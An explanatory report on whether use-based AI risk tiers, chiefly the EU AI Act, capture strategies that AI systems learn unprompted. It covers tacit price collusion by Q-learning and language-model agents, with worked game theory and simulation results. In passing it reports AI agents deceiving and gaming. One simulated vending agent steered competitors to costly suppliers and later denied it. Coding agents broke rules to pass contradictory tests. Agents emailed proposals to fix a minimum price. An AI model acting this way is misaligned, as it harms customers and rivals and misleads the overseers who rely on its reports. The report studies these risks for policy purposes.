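# AI risk tiers and learned strategy: can rules based on use catch collusion, deception and gaming?

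## What is a use-based risk tier, and what is a learned strategy?

A use-based risk tier is a level of legal duty assigned to an AI system based on its purpose. A learned strategy is a way of acting that a system develops through training or trial and error, without anyone specifying it. Regulators use tiers mostly for software that shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Economists and computer scientists study learned strategies, and their best-known example is pricing software that stops undercutting its rivals. Both ideas apply to AI systems that do ordinary commercial work.

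### Why lawmakers sort AI by use

The leading example of a tiered law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It divides AI systems into four levels: banned practices, high-risk uses, uses that require only disclosure, and everything else, for which the Act adds no rules. The European Commission puts AI-enabled video games in the lowest level and software that sorts job applicants' CVs in the high-risk level. From December 2027, high-risk uses will need risk management, documentation and human oversight.

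The same software can pose very different risks depending on its use. A program that ranks people by past performance might match players of similar skill in an online game, where a bad ranking spoils someone's game. In a recruitment office, the same program decides who gets an interview. A bad ranking there can deprive a person of a livelihood, and a bias repeated across thousands of applications can shut out a whole group. A rule for the code itself would be too strict for the game or too lax for hiring, so lawmakers regulate the use. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, explains in *Risk levels* that risk under the Act combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both depend heavily on where the software is used. *Recital 26*, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, likewise calls for rules that fit the "intensity and scope of the risks".

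Sorting by use is also practical, because a company knows what its product is for before selling it. The class of a system therefore depends on its intended purpose, the use for which the provider says the system is meant. For example, the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software for judging creditworthiness as high-risk when it assesses individual people but not when it assesses companies. The guidelines defend the short list of high-risk uses as a way to spare most AI systems needless burdens.

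*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes risk-based regulation as the dominant approach worldwide, but adds that no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. In addition to its use-based tiers, the EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing notes.

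### How a system reaches a strategy that nobody wrote down

An optimiser is a system that adjusts its behaviour to raise a score, such as profit, clicks or points in a game. Researchers usually call this score the reward. One common way to build an optimiser is reinforcement learning, which trains the system by trial and error so that actions that bring more reward become more likely. The designer specifies the possible actions and the reward, but not the strategy for earning it. The technique is attractive because people can often recognise a good result far more easily than they can write down how to get one.

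Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that economists have used heavily to study pricing software. The program keeps a table in which each row is a situation, each column is an action, and each cell holds an estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that situation. After every move, the program adjusts the cell for that move towards the reward it just received plus the highest estimate in the new situation's row. Because the update includes that estimate, consequences several steps away can affect the estimate for the original action.

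Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sets either a high or a low price every morning. If both set the high price, each earns 10. If both set the low price, each earns 6. If only one sets the low price, it takes most of the traffic and earns 14, while the other earns 2. On any single day, a station earns more with the low price whatever its rival does (14 rather than 10 if the rival's price is high, 6 rather than 2 if it is low), so two owners who consider only today's profit will both set the low price. Economists call this the competitive price, the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The high price is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit.

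Now one owner hands the pricing to a Q-learning program whose only reward is profit and whose "situation" is the prices of the last few days. Suppose the rival answers every cut with three days of low prices. A cut brings in 14 on the first day and 6 on each of the next three, or 32 in all. Keeping the price high for those four days brings in 40. Once the program has tried both often enough, its table holds the larger number for the high price, and it stops cutting, although its code contains nothing about price wars. If the rival also uses a learning program, both stations keep the price high and drivers pay it, even though the two owners have never communicated.

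This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Researchers often measure it with a collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture. If the two stations each average a profit of 9 a day, the index is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.75.

The example assumes a rival that already retaliates. Whether two untrained programs will both learn to retaliate is an empirical question. Q-learning programs have done so in simulations, but *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists reasons to doubt that such programs matter much in practice: their training is long and costly, and competitors can exploit them. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) treats tacit collusion between learning programs as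 a hypothetical risk, because competition authorities have had almost no cases from which to judge it. Real markets also keep changing while the software learns, and rival firms differ in ways that make a common price harder to reach. Businesses and other stakeholders who responded to Japan's competition authority called parallel conduct of this kind "somewhat unrealistic".

Language-model agents weaken one of these doubts. A language-model agent is a large language model that takes actions over many steps, such as setting prices or writing to customers, usually towards a goal stated in ordinary words. It doesn't need long training in the market, because its general training is already complete. Fish and colleagues told their agents to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that they retaliate against low prices or avoid price wars, and prices still settled above the competitive level.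 The strategy must have come from something in the models' general training, but it is not yet known what.

A system can learn a strategy through trial and error at the task itself or through earlier training on other material. The difference may matter a lot for the law. A company that builds a pricing tool on someone else's language model may not have trained any model itself, and may have no record of where the tool's behavior came from.

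### Deception and reward hacking

Besides high prices, an optimiser can stumble on deception. Deception is hard to define for software because the everyday meaning involves an intent to mislead, and it is unclear what it would mean for a sales agent made of code to intend anything. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, defines deception by its effects instead. A message counts as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits the sender or could do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what happens when one side of a deal has better information with a seller who dresses up a used car to hide its condition. That seller easily meets the survey's definition. A chatbot that invents a historical date does not, because it gains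 nothing from the reader's mistake. Researchers call that kind of error hallucination.

The definition is useful, but it still relies partly on mental states. It compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, so somebody has to establish what the system "believed", in practice by looking at its records or written reasoning. These are sometimes revealing. Futurism described an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude in a simulated vending business, that deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied doing so.

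Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This happens because the score is almost always a stand-in for what people actually want. For example, a shop agent rewarded for the number of items sold can score highly by selling everything below cost. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) traces the idea through a decade of safety research and reports that the problem grows as systems are optimised more strongly for an imperfect score. One of the tests it describes, ImpossibleBench, isolates the behaviour by giving coding agents tasks in which the automatic tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule.

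Collusion, deception and reward hacking harm different parties, which affects whether anyone looks for them. Reward hacking mostly hurts the firm that runs the system, so the firm has a strong reason to look for it. Tacit collusion gives the firm the profit it asked for at its customers' expense, so the firm has less reason to look for it. Deceiving customers can help or hurt the firm, since it may bring in money at first and lead to lawsuits later.

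### Who chose the strategy: designer, user or nobody

People also put harmful strategies into software on purpose, and these are often confused with learned strategies in public discussion. Asking who chose the harmful behaviour helps to tell them apart.

A designed strategy is one that a person chose when building or configuring the system. For example, poster sellers on Amazon's US marketplace agreed to fix prices and then wrote code that made their pricing software carry out the agreement, according to the US Justice Department, as quoted by the OECD. Two British poster sellers did much the same. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, caught them in 2016, and in *AI and collusion* (2026) it calls this type of conduct unambiguously illegal.

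In an ordered strategy, a user tells a general-purpose system to do something harmful. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a die-roll game in which people earned more for reporting higher numbers and nobody could check the roll. Some participants wrote instructions for a human or AI agent to report on their behalf, and the human agents earned a bonus for complying. When the instructions asked for outright cheating, the human agents complied 42% of the time and the language model GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the same title.

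In a learned strategy, the builder and user specify a goal, and a harmful behaviour that neither of them specified turns out to serve it.

The border between ordered and learned strategies is less clear than these definitions suggest. In another part of their study, Köbis and colleagues varied how people could instruct a machine. Of those who reported the die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The share fell to about 75% among people who had to write an explicit rule for the machine, about half among those who chose a set of training examples, and about 15% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The experiment measured what people ask for, so it is a poor guide to what strategies a machine would find unprompted. But it suggests that setting a vague profit goal is sometimes a way to ask for cheating without saying so. A strategy can therefore be learned,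 in the sense that nobody spelled it out, and still be welcome to the person who benefits.

Real cases are even harder to sort. The Max Planck Institute mentions a ride-hailing algorithm that moved drivers around to create an artificial shortage, a rental-pricing tool at the centre of price-fixing allegations, and German petrol stations whose prices appeared to move in step. It comments that these systems were "likely never explicitly told to cheat", but "likely" is an important qualification. The rental tool looks like the weakest of the three examples, because its marketing, which Köbis and colleagues quote, promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", which is close to a design specification.

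An outsider also cannot tell from prices whether a strategy was designed, ordered or learned. The CMA describes a "predictable agent" scenario, in which firms use algorithms that follow a price leader and punish anyone who deviates, with no agreement between the firms. A programmer could easily write that rule, but a learning program could also arrive at it unaided, and the prices would look the same. Inside the firm, a designed strategy leaves code or emails and an ordered one leaves an instruction, while a learned one may leave no evidence except the behaviour itself.

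The distinction concerns where a strategy came from, not who should answer for the harm. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." A legal system could sensibly hold a firm liable for a strategy that nobody in the firm chose.

### Five cases

Five systems will serve as test cases.

- A Q-learning program sets prices at a petrol station. Adaptive pricing software spread through German petrol stations from 2017, as Hammond and colleagues recount, and plain Q-learning is a simplified stand-in for whatever the commercial products do.
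- A language-model agent prices goods on an online marketplace. Fish and colleagues report that Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace and the largest in China, has adopted a pricing tool of this general kind.
- A bidder in advertising auctions decides how much to offer for each slot on a web page. Here collusion pushes prices down, because the bidders are buyers, and the seller of the space loses. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) places fully autonomous learners at the far end of a range that begins with software that merely carries out a human cartel's plans.
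- A bidder in an electricity market offers a power company's output for sale. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) sketches how such bidders could settle on inflated prices, as a scenario and without a documented instance.
- A language-model agent runs a small vending business and deals with its customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had put seven such machines into offices by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), with agents choosing the stock, the prices and the suppliers and taking requests over a chat service.

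Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the vending project led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulated version, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and has to cope with late deliveries and hostile suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covered a version with several competing agents that could email one another, and one proposed a minimum price. Because the agents communicated, this was explicit rather than tacit collusion.

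All five systems have ordinary stated purposes: selling petrol, pricing second-hand goods, buying advertising, selling power and running a snack machine. The Bundesnetzagentur lists customer-service chatbots and personalised product suggestions, which are similar to the last of these, among the applications that pose no particular risk. An honest statement of purpose will not include a learned strategy, because nobody knew about the strategy when they wrote the statement.

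Learned strategies might cluster in certain kinds of work, such as markets where a few sellers meet day after day, and a list of uses could then catch them without mentioning them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) objects on principle that risk in complex systems is not a fixed property of the artefact. Taken at full strength, that objection would count against nearly any label that a regulator fixes in advance, so it cannot replace evidence about particular systems. A list can go wrong by leaving out uses in which harmful strategies arise, and also by directing regulators' effort to uses in which they do not. The question is therefore whether a list of uses picks out the systems in which such strategies arise.

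## Where does the EU AI Act place pricing, bidding and sales agents?

The AI Act almost certainly leaves all five systems out of its high-risk class. An agent that chats with customers must make clear that it is an AI system. The Act's ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques applies to every AI system, whatever its purpose. The Act places few other duties on software that sets prices, places bids or sells goods.

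The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are the most detailed guide to the boundary. They are not binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by late November. Some of the draft's examples may still change. The guidelines cannot change the rules that matter most for pricing and bidding agents, because those are in the Act itself.

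### The test for high-risk systems

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Under the definition, such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A Q-learning program and a language-model agent both fit easily. A hand-written rule that tells a petrol station to match its cheapest rival probably does not, because a person has supplied the whole rule and the software infers nothing. Whether software learned its strategy matters only at this point in the test, and what an AI system goes on to learn does not affect its class.

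Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. If it markets a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion.

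That closes the easiest loophole, but it helps only against a provider that hides a use. It doesn't help against a company whose pricing program learns to collude, because the company hasn't hidden that the program is used for pricing.

Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in their risk management, but this concept does not decide which systems are high-risk. Article 3(13) defines it as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Two pricing programs that learn to keep prices high by responding to each other are interacting, but both are still used only for pricing, so it is hard to call this misuse.

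An agent's class also doesn't depend on when it learns a strategy or how autonomously it acts. The provider assesses the intended purpose before the system goes on the market, so a strategy that emerges after six months of trading does not affect the class. The European Commission also calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under the list of high-risk uses, and concludes that human involvement cannot take a system off that list. By the same logic, removing the human cannot put a system on the list, so a pricing agent that changes prices by itself every ten minutes is in the same class as one that waits for a manager's approval.

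A system can enter the high-risk class through product law or through the list of uses. Article 6(1) sets out the product route, which covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It applies only where the law already requires an outside body to check the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarified what a safety component is. AI that only optimises performance, makes a service more efficient or adds convenience does not count, and being part of a regulated product is not enough to make AI a safety component. An agent that sets a vending machine's prices is therefore not a safety component, whatever rules apply to the machine.

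The list of uses is in Annex III, to which Article 6(2) refers. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the particular uses named within each area count. The Commission describes the list as exhaustive, although it can propose additions through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The list does not include setting the price of petrol or second-hand goods.

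Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares material for an assessment. A system that profiles people does not qualify. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database, but the authorities can overrule it. None of the five systems needs the exemption, because none is on the list. The exemption is the only part of the Annex III test that depends on a system's role in a decision and not just its named use. Because it can only remove systems from the high-risk class, such as a harmless tool for filing job applications, it cannot be used to add a harmful pricing program.

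### Where the five systems land

Each of the five systems has some neighbour in Annex III, and the reasons for keeping it out differ.

| System | Nearest high-risk use | Why the system stays out | Must it disclose that it is AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol-station pricing program | Safety components in the supply of gas | The entry leaves out the oil sector, and pricing has no safety function | No, it talks to nobody |
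| Marketplace pricing agent | Credit scoring of individuals | It prices goods and does not judge whether a person can repay | Yes, if it negotiates with buyers |
| Advertising bidder | Placing targeted job advertisements | Other commercial advertising is not on the list | No |
| Electricity bidder | Safety components in the supply of electricity | It optimises revenue and protects nothing physical | No |
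| Vending agent | Recruiting and managing staff | It sells snacks and recruits nobody | Yes, unless this is obvious |

The electricity bidder comes closest to falling under the entry. The European Commission counts power producers, market operators and other electricity market participants among the businesses that the entry concerns, provided a member state has designated them as critical, so the firm that runs the bidder may well qualify. The bidder itself is not a safety component, because a safety component has to protect people or property from physical harm. The draft guidelines exclude software that only optimises the cost or efficiency of infrastructure. They also exclude software designed only to prevent non-physical harm, and an inflated electricity bill is harm of that kind.

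One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that forecasts imbalances in the grid, for instance at 15-minute intervals, and whose forecasts directly influence market players. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead those players, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the electricity supply. It still puts the system outside the high-risk class because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

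That example may be dropped from the final guidelines, because the July amendment, which came after the draft, confirms that AI counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. But the change would do little about learned strategies, since a bidder that has learned to hold back supply until prices rise is earning the reward its owner chose, not malfunctioning.

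Whether an advertising bidder is high-risk depends on what it advertises. Annex III lists placing targeted job advertisements as part of recruitment, so a bidder built for that purpose could be high-risk, while the same software buying space for shoe advertisements is not. If both learn to hold their bids down, website owners lose money in the same way. The Act treats them differently because some job-seekers might never see a vacancy, which is a sensible concern but unrelated to the bidding.

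The vending agent could become high-risk by taking on more work. An agent that runs a café and also picks the staff would fall under the employment entry. If a provider advertised its agent as able to run any small business, including hiring, the agent would probably fall under that entry from the first day, however buyers used it. A shopkeeper who bought an agent meant only for sales and used it to screen job applicants could legally become its provider, with the provider's duties. In each case, the classification depends on the agent's effect on applicants, not on how it treats customers and suppliers.

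Openly marketing a pricing tool as a way to raise prices would not make it high-risk under the Act. The makers of the American rental-pricing tool advertised higher rents, and Article 3(12) treats sales material as evidence of a system's intended purpose. But raising rents is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

A rule on linked systems comes closer to the way collusion works. Where several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, so that a company cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a recruitment tool into modules that read CVs, score them and rank the scores. The Commission extends the rule to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", but only where those actions jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. Pricing agents at the two petrol stations would not meet this condition even if they had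 learned to follow each other, because the stations have separate owners with separate purposes, neither of which is on the high-risk list. The rule therefore misses tacit collusion, in which agents behave jointly without a joint plan.

Article 50 may require disclosure to customers for two of the five systems. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI that interacts directly with people have had to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious from the context. Providers of systems that generate text or images must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The European Union gave providers whose products were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. These duties are useful, but a customer who knows they are dealing with AI can still believe its false claim about stock or refunds. The duty to disclose also covers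 only interactions with people, so it does not apply when an agent emails a competitor's agent to propose a minimum price, as happened in one simulated vending competition.

### Why health insurance pricing is on the list

Annex III does cover one kind of pricing. Entry 5(c) classifies AI as high-risk when it assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. This would be an odd choice if the list were meant to select systems by their capacity to learn harmful strategies.

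The European Commission gives an example of a system that falls under the entry. It predicts the annual medical cost of a group of customers, then adds expenses and a profit margin to set the premium. Insurers have long done this calculation, and the system need not learn anything from rivals' prices. Car and home insurance are not on the list. A reinforcement-learning program that adjusted an insurer's car premiums every day in response to competitors would therefore not be high-risk, although it is much closer to the setting in which economists worry about collusion.

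The reason, given in Recital 58 of the Act, is that pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance can affect a person's livelihood, and badly designed systems can lead to exclusion and discrimination. The list is based on how severely a system can harm one person, whereas collusion typically does a small amount of harm to each of many people. Being priced out by every health insurer harms a person far more than paying 4% too much for petrol, even if the total cost to all drivers is large.

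The high-risk class would also probably do little about collusion among health insurers. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider would have to check whether its system charges disabled customers unfairly, but it could probably meet its duties without ever running the system against a competitor's program to see whether premiums drift upwards. A recital in the European Union's 2026 amendment leaves some room for a stricter reading, because it includes "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. But providers will test for collusion only if they see it as a risk, and little in the text would prompt them to see it that way.

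One new annex in the same amendment does sort AI by how it works, with separate codes for "AI systems that learn from their environment" and for emerging technologies including agentic AI. The codes record which technologies an inspection body is competent to assess, so they don't affect whether a system is high-risk. But they suggest that describing learning systems in a statute is not the main obstacle.

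### The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques

Outside the tiers, Article 5 prohibits certain practices, and the European Commission's list of nine begins with harmful manipulation and deception. This ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. It covers sales agents as well as recruitment tools because it depends on what a system does to people, not on the Act's list of uses.

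To prove a breach, a regulator would have to establish four things. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

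The words "objective or effect" matter a great deal for learned strategies because an effect alone is enough. If the ban required an objective, a company could answer that nobody had wanted its agent to lie. The word "purposefully" makes the ban harder to apply to these strategies, since it is unclear what purpose a program has when it finds by chance a technique that sells.

In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets the ban on manipulation broadly. It says a system can learn manipulative techniques from training data that contains many examples of them, or by gaming the human feedback used in its training, and it does not require that anyone at the company intended this. It makes an allowance where the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions, though how much testing counts as suitable is open to argument. Still,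 this is the clearest place in the EU's AI rules where a strategy that nobody specified can put a company in breach.

The requirement of significant harm excludes most commercial deception. Suppose a sales agent learns to increase sales by falsely telling customers that only one item is left. A customer might lose a couple of euros on a chocolate bar, but could lose their savings on a used car or a pension plan. Whether the agent breaks the law therefore depends on what it is selling. Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator could try to add up many small losses, but it is not settled whether 50,000 overpriced chocolate bars amount to significant harm to a group of people.

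Collusion probably escapes the ban entirely. A driver who pulls into one of the two petrol stations sees the true price on the sign and makes an informed decision. Collusion deprives the driver of a cheaper option but doesn't impair their judgement. The ban is even less likely to cover the bidding agents, because they mostly deal with an auctioneer's software, and it is hard to see whose informed decision a low bid would impair.

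The EU's newest prohibition shows that lawmakers can go further. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider cannot defend itself by pointing to its stated purpose, because the ban covers both systems meant to produce such material and systems that were never meant to, if their training or capabilities make it a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing.

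The same wording would fit some learned strategies fairly well. If prices rise in run after run when a pricing agent is tested in a simulated market, the outcome is reproducible, and once the results are published it is also foreseeable. The harm is harder to recognise outside the laboratory. One forbidden image is enough to show that a system produces them, but one high price may only mean that costs went up or a rival ran out of stock.

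### When the rules apply

No high-risk duties are in force yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards for companies to follow were late. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

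According to the Official Journal, the authoritative record, the European Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The text of Parliament's position confirms the 16 June date (European Parliament, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) also reports. The research service differs from the Official Journal, giving 29 May as the date the EU adopted the amendment.

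The Act also generally lets a company keep selling a high-risk system that it lawfully put on the market before the relevant date, without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The design test is hard to apply to software that keeps learning. A health insurer's pricing program could behave quite differently in 2029 than in 2027 even if no engineer had modified it, and it is unclear whether that would count as a change of design.

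### Colorado and South Korea

Other laws with risk tiers have made similar choices. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, attached duties to AI that makes or substantially influences "consequential decisions" about individuals, in fields such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. These included decisions about cost, so a rental-pricing tool might have been covered, but the main duty was to prevent discrimination, and a tool that overcharges every tenant equally does not discriminate. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The 2024 wording shows Colorado's approach, but may not reflect what companies there must do today. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes fines. It singles out "high-impact" AI in listed areas, including hiring, loan screening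 and energy supply. An AI agent that bids in electricity markets would have a stronger link to that list than to the EU's, although the Korean definition also requires a significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. Like the EU's Act, neither law lists petrol pricing, advertising auctions or snack sales.

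## How can pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without being told to?

In computer simulations, pairs of simple learning programs reliably end up charging well above the competitive price, although they are programmed only to maximize profit. Economists largely agree on that result but disagree about whether the programs learn to punish price cuts, as members of a cartel might, or merely fail to discover that undercutting is profitable.

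### Why the threat of low prices can keep prices high

Suppose two sellers each set a low or a high price in every round, and neither sees the other's price until both have chosen. The table gives one seller's profit.

| | Rival prices low | Rival prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices low | 10 | 22 |
| Seller prices high | 3 | 15 |

Like the two petrol stations, sellers who consider only a single round both price low, and earn 10 instead of 15.

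Repetition can change this. Suppose each seller prices high until somebody prices low, and from then on prices low for ever. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to profit one round ahead compared with profit today. Profit two rounds ahead then has weight δ², and so on. A seller that always prices high earns

15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15/(1 − δ).

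A seller that undercuts earns 22 once and 10 in every later round, which comes to 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Pricing high is at least as good when

15/(1 − δ) ≥ 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ, so δ must be at least 7/12, or about 0.58. The threat is also credible, because once both sellers price low, a seller that went back to the high price alone would earn 3 instead of 10.

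Temporary punishment can be enough to deter undercutting. If the sellers return to high prices after two low rounds, an undercutter gains 7 today and loses 5 in each of those two rounds. Undercutting then brings no net gain if 5δ + 5δ² ≥ 7, which requires δ to be at least about 0.78. A single low round is never enough here, because a later loss of 5 cannot outweigh an immediate gain of 7.

High prices can be stable between patient sellers, but so can both sellers pricing low forever. We can't tell from the arithmetic which outcome two untrained programs would reach.

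### The standard experiment

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied this question in a simulated market, and most later work repeats or modifies its design. Two Q-learning programs sell similar products. In every round they simultaneously choose from a list of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program then sees both prices and collects its profit.

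Demand follows a logit formula, under which a small price difference moves some customers but not all of them. Seller 1 sells the quantity

q₁ = e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a₁ and a₂ measure the products' quality, and a₀ measures the appeal of buying neither. The parameter μ reflects how much customers' tastes differ. As it approaches zero, everybody buys the better deal. Profit is the quantity sold times the gap between price and unit cost.

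In the main experiment, both products have quality 2 and unit cost 1, with μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0. For these values, *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a competitive price of 1.473, at which each seller earns 0.223 a round, and a monopoly price of 1.925, at which each earns 0.338. According to the formula, about 6% of customers buy nothing at the competitive price and 27% at the monopoly price.

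After each round, a program updates one cell of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

- Q(s, a) is the cell for price a in situation s. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous round.
- π is the profit the program has just earned.
- s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in its row of the table.
- δ is the weight on the next round, as before. Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95.
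- α is the learning rate, which determines how far new experience replaces the old estimate. In the main experiment it is 0.15.

The two-price market shows how slowly this works. With δ = 0.95, pricing low forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200, and pricing high forever is worth 300. Suppose a program's cell for the high price holds 200. Both sellers price high, the program earns 15, and the best entry in the new row is also 200. The new estimate is 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.95 × 200) = 200.75, so a round of cooperation has raised it by only 0.75. The table in the real experiment has 3,375 cells (225 situations × 15 prices), and each round changes only one.

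The program picks prices at random at first, then less and less often, because if it always chose the price with the highest estimate, it would never try most of the others. The chance of a random choice in round t is e^(−βt), where β sets how fast experimentation fades. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the program still picks at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2% of the time after a million.

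Once both programs have settled, the collusion index summarises the outcome:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index measures only profit, so it cannot show why prices are high. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two programs picking prices at random forever would score about 0.5, because most of the 15 prices are above the competitive price.

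### What Calvano and colleagues found

The index settled between 0.70 and 0.90 at all the learning rates and exploration speeds that Calvano and colleagues tried. It averaged 0.85 in the main experiment, equivalent to a profit of about 0.32 for each seller. Adding competitors lowered the index to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, but did not eliminate the effect. Random swings in demand lowered it to between 0.70 and 0.80, and a rival that entered and left at random lowered it to below 0.60.

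The programs took between 400,000 and several million rounds to learn. The average for one typical setting was 850,000 rounds, which would take about eight years if the programs set a price every five minutes. Prices began to rise long before the programs had settled, but the long learning time is still the experiment's most obvious weakness as a forecast.

Calvano and colleagues define collusion as most economists do, as a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting, so they did not treat high profit alone as proof of it. An earlier study had found high prices even among programs that could not remember a rival's last move and so could not punish it, which looked more like a mistake than a strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed their own programs' memory, and prices fell nearly to the competitive level. When they instead made the programs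 impatient, with δ at 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Both results are consistent with punishment keeping prices high.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers tested directly for punishment. They took two programs whose pricing strategies had stabilized, forced one to undercut the other for a single round, and then let both carry on as they had learned to. The rival cut its own price in the next round. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it typically dropped to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to undercut earned less total profit than it would have otherwise, with profits from later rounds discounted.

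None of the programs learned grim trigger, probably because it is less robust to experimentation than a punishment that ends. While the programs still pick prices at random, one of them soon undercuts the other by accident, and grim trigger would then keep both prices low for a very long time.

### Sellers who move in turn

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, each responding to its rival's current price. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller took every customer.

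In a 2020 draft of Klein's paper, 667 of 1,000 runs with seven possible prices ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, where profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of those runs, the programs reached the highest joint profit available. When Klein forced a price cut in these 241 runs, a short price war followed and left the undercutting program worse off.

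When the programs could choose among 25 prices, they instead undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. Petrol prices in some real markets follow a similar pattern. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but equilibrium strategies don't explain this, because in almost every run at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy.

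### Did the programs learn to punish, or fail to explore?

According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Calvano and colleagues distinguished "genuine" from "spurious" collusion in a 2023 paper. Collusion is genuine when reward and punishment sustain the high prices, and spurious when the programs have not found the price cut that would increase their profits.

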